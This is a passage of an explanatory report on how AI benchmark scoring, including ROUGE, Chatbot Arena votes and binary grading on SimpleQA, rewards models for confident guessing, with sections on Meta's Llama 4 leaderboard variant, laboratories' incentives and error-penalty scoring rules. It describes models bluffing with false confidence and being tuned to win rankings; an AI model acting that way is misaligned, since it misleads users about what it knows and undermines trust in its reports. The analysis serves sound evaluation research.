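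ROUGE was therefore a poor guide to whether a summary was faithful to its source. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its three versions had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.20 with the annotators' judgments. An automatic test of whether the article logically implied the summary managed 0.43. When Maynez and colleagues used that test to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article, the share of fully supported summaries rose from BertS2S's 26.9% to 31.5%, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. A group that judged the result by ROUGE would have rejected the improvement. (Maynez and colleagues themselves left a fifth system out of the human study because it had scored badly on ROUGE and a similar automatic measure.)

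It is much harder to show that ROUGE caused systems to invent facts. Most developers trained their systems to predict the words of the reference summaries and used ROUGE afterwards to compare the results. The references were also a problem, because a BBC summary is the sentence that introduces the article, and it often contains a name or a date that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. A system trained on such sentences learns to add details even when the article doesn't supply them.

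*FEQA* (2020) provides evidence for this explanation. Two systems trained on XSum made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences. Systems trained on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories, which mostly reuse the article's wording, were significantly more faithful. ROUGE was the usual measure for both datasets, so it can't account for the difference. The system with the highest ROUGE score in the table above was also the most faithful, which is the opposite of what would happen if ROUGE simply rewarded invention.

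The most that this case shows is neglect. ROUGE gave nobody a reason to look for invented facts, and for years few people did.

Researchers devised new measures that compare a summary with its source, and some also changed how they trained summarisers. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) says that they took up this work partly because they had found that summaries full of invented details could score well. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) describes a summariser trained with a reward for factual accuracy, and still gives its ROUGE scores alongside the new measures. The new measures have so far supplemented ROUGE but not replaced it. Maynez and colleagues would not have wanted them to replace it entirely, because a system can pass a test of faithfulness by copying the article's first sentence, just as a model can avoid all errors by never answering.

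### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

The clearest case of a company tuning a model for a ranking involves users' votes. Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 with academic backing, later took the name LMArena and is now just Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The operator converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate players in sports and games. On the Arena's scale, a model that is d points ahead of another should win this share of their decided contests:

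1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 11 points corresponds to winning about 52% of the time, and a lead of 100 points to about 64%.

In April 2025 Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces in *llama 4*, credited an "experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The version that people could download was different. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that LMArena promised to test that version too and publish the results. Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks rather than users' votes, ranks the released Maverick 15th of the 101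 models it was tracking at the time.

In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests behind the score. The experimental model gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, which The Decoder took as a sign that Meta had tuned it for the leaderboard.

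The ranking itself was probably a large part of Meta's reason for tuning a chatbot to please people. Meta reported the score of one version in its announcement but released a different version to the public. A desire to please customers would be a more plausible explanation if Meta had released the version that people liked.

### Private tests on the Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that Meta had tested 27 variants anonymously on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and that Google had tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. A developer could see how each variant scored and make only the best one public. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, so they had a stake in the result as well as first-hand experience.

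Testing many variants can raise a developer's score by luck. Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores is probably an overestimate. To check this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

Testing several variants can also raise a developer's score because the variants really differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which the company considered good enough to release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. A developer that tested both could gain those places without building anything new.

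LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It estimated that the luck from testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes and fades as new votes come in. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also rejected a simulation in the paper because the result depended on the assumed spread of the variants' scores, and expanded on this criticism in *Feedback on Figure 7*.

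LMArena seems to be right that luck plays only a small part. A 17-point gap is not unusual between two scores that each have a margin of about 20 points. But LMArena also concedes what matters most for how rankings shape models, which is that developers use votes to choose among versions of a model. It says the Arena helps developers identify their best models and calls this "a good thing". At least one developer had as many as 27 versions to choose from. For ordinary accuracy benchmarks, we mostly have to infer that developers select versions this way. Whether the chosen version is better depends on what the voters reward.

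Developers can also train on the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
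|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena objects that a language model judging a fixed set of requests isn't the same as people voting on new ones, so the experiment can't show how many places a developer would gain on the real leaderboard. It does show, under controlled conditions, that a model can get much better at winning this kind of comparison without gaining knowledge. Some of that improvement may be useful, because people who use chatbots seldom ask multiple-choice questions, and MMLU doesn't measure how well a model handles their actual requests.

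Arena later changed its rules in ways that would have caught the Llama 4 substitution. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which sets out the policy as of April 2026, requires developers who enter a model shortly before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ. If a model collected its votes before release, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

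The 2026 policy still allows developers to select variants by votes. They may test several, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is finished. Singh and colleagues had asked the operator to publish every variant's score and to set a firm limit on private tests, suggesting three at a time.

### Do voters prefer confident answers?

None of this shows that the Arena made models overconfident. That would require voters to favour confident-sounding answers over correct ones, and the evidence that they do is indirect.

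Voters respond to style. In August 2024 LMSYS, the group that then ran the Arena, recalculated the rankings to remove the effects of an answer's length and its use of headings, bold type and lists. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters also tended to favour the answer on the left in contests that arose in the middle of a conversation, a bias the operator now corrects for. The effect of formatting is only weak evidence that voters prefer confidence, because an answer of any length or format can be cautious or overconfident.

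There is slightly better evidence that votes don't track correctness closely. The Decoder quotes a critic who noticed small models "with little to no real-world knowledge" near the top of the ranking. Arena, which runs the ranking, acknowledged that checking facts is slow and that "factuality may not always be reflected in human preference votes" when it introduced a ranking that combines votes with a measure of factual accuracy. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates the combined ranking to 14 July 2026. Users have to switch it on, so the default ranking still relies on voters to judge factual accuracy. In October 2026 Arena added a separate index for agents, one part of which measures "deceptive completion".

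A simple model shows what one would need to know. Suppose one chatbot guesses, with probability p of being right, and the other says "I don't know". A share k of voters can tell whether the guess is right. They vote for it if it is, and for the honest chatbot if it isn't. The other voters can't tell, and choose the guess with probability c. The guess then wins this share of the votes:

kp + (1 − k)c.

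In an invented example, if 30% of voters can tell whether a guess is right, and the rest choose the guess 80% of the time, a guess with a 10% chance of being right wins 59% of the votes. If 80% of voters can tell, it wins only 24%. The Arena could therefore reward bluffing heavily or punish it, depending on how many voters know the answer or look it up. Voters who already knew the answer might have had little reason to ask, except as a test.

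Leng and colleagues' findings on reward models make a large c plausible, but nobody has measured c in the same way among the Arena's voters.

### How much weight each case can bear

| Case | Evidence that the score changed the models | Relevance to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Strong. Researchers set the point at which systems declined by maximising the score. | High, though limited to questions whose answer is missing from the page |
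| ROUGE | Weak. The training summaries explain much of the invention. | Moderate. It penalised invented facts hardly at all, but played little direct part in training. |
| Chatbot Arena | Strong for Llama 4, and for the choice among variants more generally | Unproven. The documented effects concern style. |

SQuAD 2.0 is the only one of the three cases in which a leaderboard began to reward models for not answering, so the argument for reforming today's leaderboards depends on it most. But change was easier there, because each system had one job and one main score, and the organisers supplied 43,498 unanswerable questions to train on. Developers of general-purpose models now track dozens of scores, so revising a single test would influence them much less. The Llama 4 episode suggests, however, that developers will work hard to improve a single ranking if enough people watch it, and may even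 build a version of the model that they don't intend to release.

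## Why does nobody change the scoring alone?

The Stanford team could change SQuAD because it controlled both the dataset and the official leaderboard. Nobody has that much control over how today's general-purpose models are evaluated. Laboratories, benchmark creators, leaderboard operators and customers each control part of how people test models and read the results. Any of them may dislike binary grading but still have a reason to keep it while the others do.

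### Two laboratories with the same knowledge

Suppose two laboratories each have a model that knows 60 of the 100 answers on a test. Either model could guess the other 40, and one guess in five would be right. One laboratory lets its model guess, and the other trains its model to abstain.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank | Binary grading | Error penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 |
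| Abstainer | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

With a penalty of L points per error, the guesses add 40 × (0.2 − 0.8L) points, or 8 − 32L. They raise the score if L is below 0.25 and lower it if L is above 0.25.

Under binary grading, the choices of laboratories A and B lead to these scores, with A's first:

| | B guesses | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A guesses | 68, 68 | 68, 60 |
| A abstains | 60, 68 | 60, 60 |

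Model A scores eight points more by guessing than by abstaining, whatever model B does, and B faces the same choice. So both guess and tie at 68. If both abstained, they would still tie, and each would give 32 fewer false answers.

If the laboratories would rather sell the more honest model, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each one's best individual choice leaves them all worse off. If they don't mind the errors, only their users lose, and the laboratories have no reason to coordinate.

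Eight points is a lot to give up when Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 are one point apart on the index at the top of Google DeepMind's table. Telling the model to guess during the test, as Epoch AI now does, can sometimes recover the points, but only if the operator allows it.

A leaderboard operator that changes its scoring first risks losing publicity to one that doesn't. Suppose two leaderboards use the same questions, but only one adopts a 1-point penalty for wrong answers. The guesser's laboratory will quote the leaderboard without the penalty, where its model leads by 68 to 60, and the abstainer's laboratory will quote the other. If most laboratories have trained guessers, the leaderboard without the penalty gets most of the publicity.

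Laboratories do choose benchmarks selectively in this way. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogued the 231 benchmarks that 11 large developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. An operator that changes its scoring rules risks its benchmark becoming one of the many that hardly any developers highlight.

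The new rule doesn't need everyone's support, however. Let w be the share of a laboratory's concern that goes to the leaderboard with the penalty, and 1 − w the share that goes to the old one. The guesser's weighted average score is

68(1 − w) + 36w = 68 − 32w.

The abstainer scores 60 on both, so abstaining is better once w exceeds one quarter. This threshold rises with the accuracy of the guesses. If two guesses in five were right, w would have to exceed two thirds. A partial change would therefore discourage the least plausible guesses first, and more operators would have to change their scoring to discourage the rest.

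### Why competitors want a fixed rule

In practice, a score is useful largely because competitors are scored by the same rule, so a laboratory cannot change the rule as freely as the example assumes. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) compares a benchmark dataset to a professional basketball court, whose standard lines make a win in Toronto comparable to a win in New Orleans.

The history of shared benchmarks starts with W. H. Highleyman, a Bell Labs researcher who in the early 1960s offered other laboratories a dataset of 1,800 handwritten letters and digits. Until then, inventors of character-recognition methods had mostly tested their own work. The inventors of one method had reported an accuracy of 78.4%, but Highleyman and a colleague measured 19.6% when they ran it on the shared data.

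If a laboratory announced a win under its own error penalty, rivals could reasonably suspect that it had chosen the penalty after seeing the results. The choice of penalty can decide which model wins, as it did among OpenAI's own models on SimpleQA.

Highleyman called his dataset incomplete and temporary, and wanted a better one to replace it. Researchers adopted it anyway because it was available. Orr and Kang add that people who build an improved dataset usually have to present it as a supplement to the established one.

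They use the Netflix Prize to show what competition adds. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could beat the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10%. About 40,000 teams formed to compete. The winners reached the target in June 2009 by combining 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the combination because the gain in accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. By then the company also had a streaming service, and predicting what people would watch had become more useful than predicting how they would rate it.

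The target Netflix set in 2006 still determined who won its prize in 2009. Competitors will work for years to improve a score that the sponsor no longer needs if that score determines who wins. But Netflix did not run the winning system, and an AI laboratory can likewise release a different model from the one that earned it a high place on a leaderboard, as Meta did with Llama 4.

### What laboratories get from a release table

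Baack and colleagues argue that the benchmarks in model announcements now serve "market positioning" more than scientific comparison. Much of their evidence concerns how benchmarks are labeled. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that cite it present it that way. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

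Nearly three quarters of the announcements cite at least one of five tests of general knowledge, among them GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues think that laboratories use these scores to suggest progress towards artificial general intelligence, and so towards systems that could replace human labour. Six of the 15 most popular benchmarks in their data also appear in the meta-evaluation by Kalai and colleagues, or are closely related to tests that do. Baack and colleagues classify only one of the 15, SimpleQA, as a test of factuality.

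An error penalty would make this kind of advertising less effective. In the example above, it lowers the best score from 68 to 60, so a table using the new rule would look worse than last year's. On a hard test, scores could even be negative. At a penalty of 3, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −56 on SimpleQA, a result few companies would want to advertise.

The study is limited evidence of motive because Baack and colleagues inferred the laboratories' aims from what they published. They also left out model cards, where OpenAI and Anthropic do report errors. They firmly document that laboratories select and relabel benchmarks, but it is a reasonable guess that laboratories keep binary grading because it makes their models look better.

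The link to investors is weaker still. Orr and Kang write that companies use benchmark statistics "to generate hype, interest, and investment". They cite the launch of Google's first Gemini models, when Google reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed records on 30, and a newspaper headline about GPT-4 beating 90% of humans in an exam. These examples show that scores were used for publicity, but not that they influenced any investor's decision. Investors can also look at revenue, customers and staff.

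Criticism of a benchmark doesn't seem to deter laboratories from citing it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly conflicted with the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in that year's announcements came after the report. The exam was new in 2025 and its use was still spreading, so mentions would probably have risen anyway. The criticism may have slowed the rise, but it clearly didn't stop it. Critics of binary grading can expect a similar response if they only publish arguments.

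### Rankings that people resent and obey

A laboratory may keep reporting accuracy even if its own staff think the measure is poor. American schools are in a similar position with the annual rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. *Rating the rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes how a change in rank can bring champagne and bonuses, or emergency meetings and fear of dismissals. Most educators criticise the magazine's methods and resent its influence, but they can't ignore the rankings because a change in rank affects how many students apply and how alumni and employers see the school.

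Sociologists call it reactivity when people change what they do because someone is measuring them. Even a dean who doesn't believe in a school ranking has to respond to applicants who believe in it or merely use it to shorten a list. Over time the school may put money and effort into whatever the ranking formula counts.

OpenAI is in a similar position to the dean, whether or not for the same reasons. Three of its researchers helped write the 2025 paper against binary grading. A year later, the individual test results that Vellum copied from OpenAI's release table for GPT-6 Astra still gave plain success rates. Persuading a laboratory's researchers is evidently not enough to change how it reports results. Espeland and Sauder's account suggests that the laboratory's audience must also change what it looks at.

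The comparison between schools and laboratories is imperfect. *U.S. News* decides what goes into its ranking of a school, while a laboratory decides what goes into its own release table and can leave out a test on which it does badly. A school can also see whether a fall in rank hurt it by counting its applications. None of these studies measured whether a laboratory's sales fell when its rank did.

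Many customers plausibly compare models by one number to save time. Artificial Analysis claims that thousands of enterprises refer to its website every day when choosing AI technology, but the site lists dozens of tests, so these visits don't show that customers look at only one number. Artificial Analysis and Arena also sell evaluations to businesses, and the buyers presumably want to know more than the public rankings show.

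### Researchers and the people who make benchmarks

An academic author's incentive comes from how the field defines progress. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) describes benchmarking as central to machine learning's research culture, and researchers have long treated a record score as the standard proof that a method works. Suppose an author invents a training method that turns the guesser from the worked example into the abstainer. The method removes all 32 false answers, but the author has to report an eight-point loss in accuracy.

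It is less certain that reviewers would reject the paper. They might be impressed by the drop in errors, and several recent papers on training models to abstain have attracted readers despite lower accuracy. There is good historical evidence that researchers are expected to compare their work on established benchmarks, but the claim that reviewers punish honest abstention is an inference from that expectation. An editor could test it by sending reviewers two versions of the same paper with different headline scores.

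Benchmark creators want other people to use their work, but 38.5% of highlighted benchmarks appear in only one release each. Creators therefore have good reason to offer a score that everyone already understands. Even SimpleQA's creators wanted a single headline number.

Many benchmark creators also work for companies. Across the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues catalogued, 43.9% of authors had an industry affiliation and 39.0% an academic one. Among benchmarks published in 2025 and highlighted by Western developers, the industry share was 64.5%. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks it had created itself.

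These figures show who writes the tests, but they are weak evidence that employers choose the scoring. OpenAI's staff gave SimpleQA its separate grade for errors and also wrote much of the case for error penalties. If anything, the figures suggest that a few large laboratories could introduce a better rule themselves, if their rivals agreed to be scored by it.

Creators also lose control over how a benchmark is used once it catches on. GPQA was meant for experiments on how people could check answers in fields where even experts struggle, but its smaller "Diamond" version became the benchmark that Western developers favour most in their announcements. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 left out the calibration error that Humanity's Last Exam also measures. A creator who wants errors to count therefore has to build the penalty into the main score, because developers can too easily leave out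 a separate figure.

### How leaderboard operators make their money

Leaderboard operators have the most direct power over scoring, and some depend on the laboratories they rank. Arena's finances are the best documented. According to the news report *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built it as an open research project, funded at first by grants and donations. It is now a company with large investors and paying customers.

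The deal terms come from SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) and from *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) by Cooley, LMArena's law firm. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* repeats the company's own revenue figure. The later revenue figure is an estimate by Sacra, which analyses private companies, in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*.

| Date | Event | Basis |
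|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Seed funding of $100 million | SiliconANGLE |
| September 2025 | First commercial product, a paid evaluation service | Company statement |
| December 2025 | Revenue at an annual rate above $30 million | Company statement |
| January 2026 | Further funding of $150 million, at a valuation of $1.7 billion | Cooley |
| June 2026 | Revenue at an annual rate of about $100 million | Sacra's estimate |

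Arena told Pulse 2.0 that it earns this money from paid evaluations for AI laboratories and other enterprises, and that it works with organisations including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Customers pay according to how much they use, so Arena's revenue grows with the number of evaluations and votes. Sacra observes that this ties Arena's growth to how actively laboratories test and release models. On another page, *Arena Early Revenue from Labs and Enterprises*, Sacra infers from the speed of the growth that a few large customers provided most of the early revenue. Arena hasn't published what each customer pays.

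Laboratories also control access to their newest models, and Arena's public ranking would be of little interest without those models. When Arena began looking for revenue, it arranged with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to let its visitors try their flagship models.

A smaller rival has a similar business. Sacra's *Design Arena* describes a voting leaderboard that had about ten employees and 5.3 million users in August 2026. The public uses it for free, and most of its revenue comes from selling private evaluations and preference data to the leading laboratories.

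Laboratories pay some of the organisations that rank them. That doesn't mean they influence the rules, and the evidence on Arena is mixed. Private testing of variants suits Arena's customers, but its rule against swapping models at release constrains them. Arena also left its factual-accuracy ranking switched off by default. It may have done this to avoid upsetting laboratories, or simply because users' preferences are what it sells.

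Payment can favour stricter scoring, because a laboratory that buys a private evaluation wants to learn where its model fails. The value of the public ranking also depends on people trusting it. Arena's difficulty is that laboratories may want generous public scores even if they want candid private ones.

Artificial Analysis depends less visibly on laboratories. It sells market intelligence, advice, data and custom benchmarking, and says in its *FAQ* that it aims to help developers, businesses and others choose the right AI technology. It calls itself independent. Its home page lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, along with banks and newspapers, among the organisations that publicly refer to its work.

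Artificial Analysis appears to have much less funding than Arena. AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation* reports that the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross provided seed money by early 2026. The jobs website Simplify lists a total of $250,000 in *Artificial Analysis*, but the benchmarking company doesn't appear to have confirmed that figure. Some of its revenue may come from laboratories, since it offers custom benchmarking, but how much is unclear.

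Artificial Analysis is an exception, because it put a test with an error penalty into its main index. Its customers may have made that easier. A business choosing a model suffers from the model's mistakes, so an operator that sells to such businesses has more reason to count them than one that earns most of its money from laboratories. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because there are so few operators to compare.

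### Would users put up with "I don't know"?

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that people would not welcome a more cautious assistant even if the rankings allowed it. The essay also appeared in Live Science as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing accepts that binary grading favours guessing and that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations. He objects on commercial grounds, because users would leave an assistant that often declined to answer and estimating uncertainty takes extra computation.

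If Xing is right about users, coordination among operators won't help much. Even if every operator adopted an error penalty on the same day, laboratories would still build models that guess, because customers would want them.

In the worked example, the abstainer withholds 8 right answers and 32 wrong ones per 100 questions. A rational user should therefore choose the guesser only if a right answer does more than four times as much good as a wrong one does harm. That could easily be true for someone trying to remember the name of a film, who will recognise the right title and lose a few seconds on a wrong one, but it is hard to believe for someone checking whether two medicines are safe together.

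But users notice every refusal immediately and may discover a false answer much later or never. This supports Xing's argument, because an assistant could lose customers by declining to answer even if its caution served them well.

Companies already sell models that often decline to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-5-thinking-mini have both declined more than half the questions on versions of SimpleQA, and their developers evidently expected the models to find customers. This is only limited evidence that customers accept such behavior, because SimpleQA consists of obscure trivia and an ordinary user would see far fewer refusals. People also choose assistants for their price, speed and skill at other tasks.

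Users' experience with hedged answers so far may be a poor guide to how they would react to better ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined how models word their answers when not asked to state their confidence. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%.

At those rates, about 170 of every 1,000 attempted answers were hedged, and about 110 of those were wrong. A user who discarded every hedged answer would lose about 60 right answers and still receive about 330 wrong ones, so users have reason to find such hedges tiresome. If a model's hedges matched its errors more closely, they would be more useful, and people might tolerate them more readily.

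A model also has options between guessing and declining. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that lacked necessary context, so a model had to ask what the user meant or choose a meaning. Models attempted to answer these questions 471 times and were wrong 52.0% of the time. Only 27 answers began by stating an assumption or mentioning the missing context. A sentence such as "I'm assuming you mean the 2019 edition" lets the user spot the mistake while still getting an answer, but binary grading gives no credit for it.

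The cost of estimating uncertainty depends on the method. Asking each question 100 times, as Wei and colleagues did, would make generating answers about 100 times as expensive. Even ten answers per question would be expensive for a service with millions of users. Damani and colleagues instead trained a model to state its confidence along with a single answer, which adds only a few words and any extra reasoning about its uncertainty. Most of the added expense is then in training, which the developer pays for once.

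A service could also reserve the expensive check for doubtful cases. Suppose it generated nine more answers only when the model was moderately confident in its first, and that this happened for one question in five. The average cost would be 1 + 0.2 × 9, or 2.8 times that of a single answer. That is still a substantial increase for a free chatbot, though a law firm might willingly pay it. Xing's point about computation is therefore a strong objection to repeated sampling, but a much weaker one to models that have learned to judge their own answers.

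His claim about users is harder for outsiders to assess, but a company could test it by giving randomly chosen users the same assistant with different confidence thresholds and counting how many came back. Neither Xing nor Kalai and colleagues report such a test. The test would have to run for months, since a user who acts on a false answer may take that long to discover the error.

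## What scoring rule would stop paying for guesses?

A leaderboard operator that wanted to stop rewarding guesses would have to choose a rule to replace binary grading. It could deduct points for errors without telling the models, tell them the penalty in advance, or ask for a probability with every answer and score that probability. Each rule requires something different from a model, and developers could exploit each in a different way.

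### The same five answers under different rules

Suppose a model has a candidate answer to each of five questions and a reasonable estimate of the chance that each is right.

| Question | Estimated chance of being right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Right |
| 2 | 80% | Right |
| 3 | 60% | Right |
| 4 | 30% | Wrong |
| 5 | 10% | Wrong |

Two versions of the model have these same five candidate answers. The bluffer gives all five and states 100% confidence in each. The careful version answers only when its confidence is above 75%, so it leaves three questions blank. If the test requires probabilities, the careful version instead gives all five answers with its actual confidence in each.

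| Rule | Bluffer | Careful version |
|---|---|---|
| Binary grading | 3 | 2 |
| Error penalty of 3 | −3 | 2 |
| 0.75 points for each abstention | 3 | 4.25 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The Brier score here is the squared gap between confidence and outcome, averaged over the five answers. Damani and colleagues use the same squared gap in their training reward. Of these rules, only binary grading puts the bluffer ahead.

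An error penalty gives the same totals whether or not the test mentions it. If the test doesn't, the model has to work out for itself how cautious to be. A model that assumed a penalty of 1 would also answer question 3, which isn't worth the risk at the actual penalty of 3. (Here it would have been lucky.)

If a benchmark's questions don't state the penalty for wrong answers, developers can still read the scoring rules and tune a model's caution to match. The model may then be equally cautious about film trivia and drug doses. OpenAI's 2025 preprint notes that when the confidence threshold is unstated, only a model that is always right can be best at every threshold, whereas stating the threshold in the question makes this possible in principle for a model that sometimes errs.

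One proposed solution is to use open rubrics, which include the scoring rule in the question. The preprint suggests telling the model the penalty for a mistake and asking it to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t.

### Penalising errors or rewarding abstention

An open rubric can describe the same incentive in two ways. It can deduct L points for an error, or it can deduct nothing and award t points for abstaining. Suppose a model gets C of N questions right, gets W wrong and leaves B blank. Its score with the abstention reward is C + tB. Since B = N − C − W and L = t/(1 − t), this equals

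C + tB = tN + (1 − t)(C − LW).

The last bracket is the score with the error penalty. N and t are the same for every model, so the two rules always rank models in the same order. For the bluffer, the right-hand side is 3.75 + 0.25 × (−3), or 3, as in the table.

Kalai and colleagues used the reward version for their main experiment because they thought its incentives were simpler to understand. It also avoids negative scores. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini scored −56 with a penalty of 3, which becomes 61 out of 100 with the equivalent reward. But a model that never answers would score 75, which an operator might find hard to explain to its readers.

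### Scoring the stated probability

Asking for a probability avoids having to choose a threshold. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The model can only change the last term, which is smallest when the model reports its actual confidence. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

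The remaining term, p(1 − p), is 0 both when the answer is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. A model could therefore get a perfect Brier score by answering every birthday question with "31 February" and stating 0% confidence. The training reward that Damani and colleagues used avoids this problem by adding a point for a right answer.

That reward is closely related to open rubrics. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of scores at single thresholds. We can see this by imagining a test that asks the same question at every threshold t from 0 to 1 and pays t for abstaining. A model with confidence q answers at all thresholds below q and abstains at the rest. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score is

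qc + (1 − q²)/2 = ½[1 + c − (q − c)²].

This is the reward c − (q − c)² from the training experiment, apart from the constant and the factor of one half. Scoring stated probabilities should therefore give the same result as testing abstention at every threshold, if the model acts on the confidence it states.

Models may not use their stated confidence to decide when to abstain. Moon compared small open models' stated confidence with whether they chose to answer when given a confidence threshold. On average, they answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. A model that followed its own stated confidence would show a difference of 100 points. A leaderboard based on Brier scores could therefore rank a model highly for its probabilities even if the model rarely used them to decide when to abstain.

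Probabilities are also awkward in conversation. OpenAI's preprint gives the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." "I don't know" would serve a user better, especially one who ignores warnings about low confidence.

### The experiment in *Nature*

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In February 2026, they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5).

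In the consistency check, each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether the answers agreed. The check returned the first answer if they did and "I don't know" if they didn't. The researchers compared the check's score with the average score of the two original answers.

The models first took the test under a closed rubric, seeing only the question, and then repeated it with the scoring rule attached. In each cell below, the first figure is the model's score without the check and the second is its score with it. The net score uses an error penalty of 1.

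| Model | Accuracy, closed rubric | Net score, closed rubric | Accuracy, open rubric | Net score, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

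With a closed rubric, the check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For GPT-5, it removes 7 right answers per 100 questions, but it also removes 30 wrong ones, cutting the share of wrong answers (accuracy minus net score) from 44% to 14%. The check is therefore worth using if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 7/30, or about a quarter of a point. For the other three models, the break-even penalty is between about 0.3 and 0.5.

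In the second column, the check already raises the score at a penalty of 1 when the models don't know about the penalty. An operator could therefore reverse this incentive by changing only the scoring.

All four models also had higher net scores when they were told about the penalty, even without the check. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. Stating the rule also removes the conflict with accuracy, because a model can follow an instruction to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 37% to 46% correct when told never to abstain, so plain accuracy had been understating its knowledge.

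The check helped with open rubrics at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9), but it worked differently at 0. A model has no reason to abstain when wrong answers aren't penalized, so the researchers had it choose the better of its two answers instead. This improved accuracy by only one or two points. The gain shows that the extra computation has some use without a penalty, but it isn't evidence that abstaining helps.

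At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the questions included the rule, so they would have scored higher by never answering. They responded to the rule, abstaining more as the threshold rose in every case but one, but they still answered too often.

SimpleQA may exaggerate this overconfidence, as Humanity's Last Exam does, because its writers selected questions that earlier models got wrong. Newer models may share some of those models' misconceptions.

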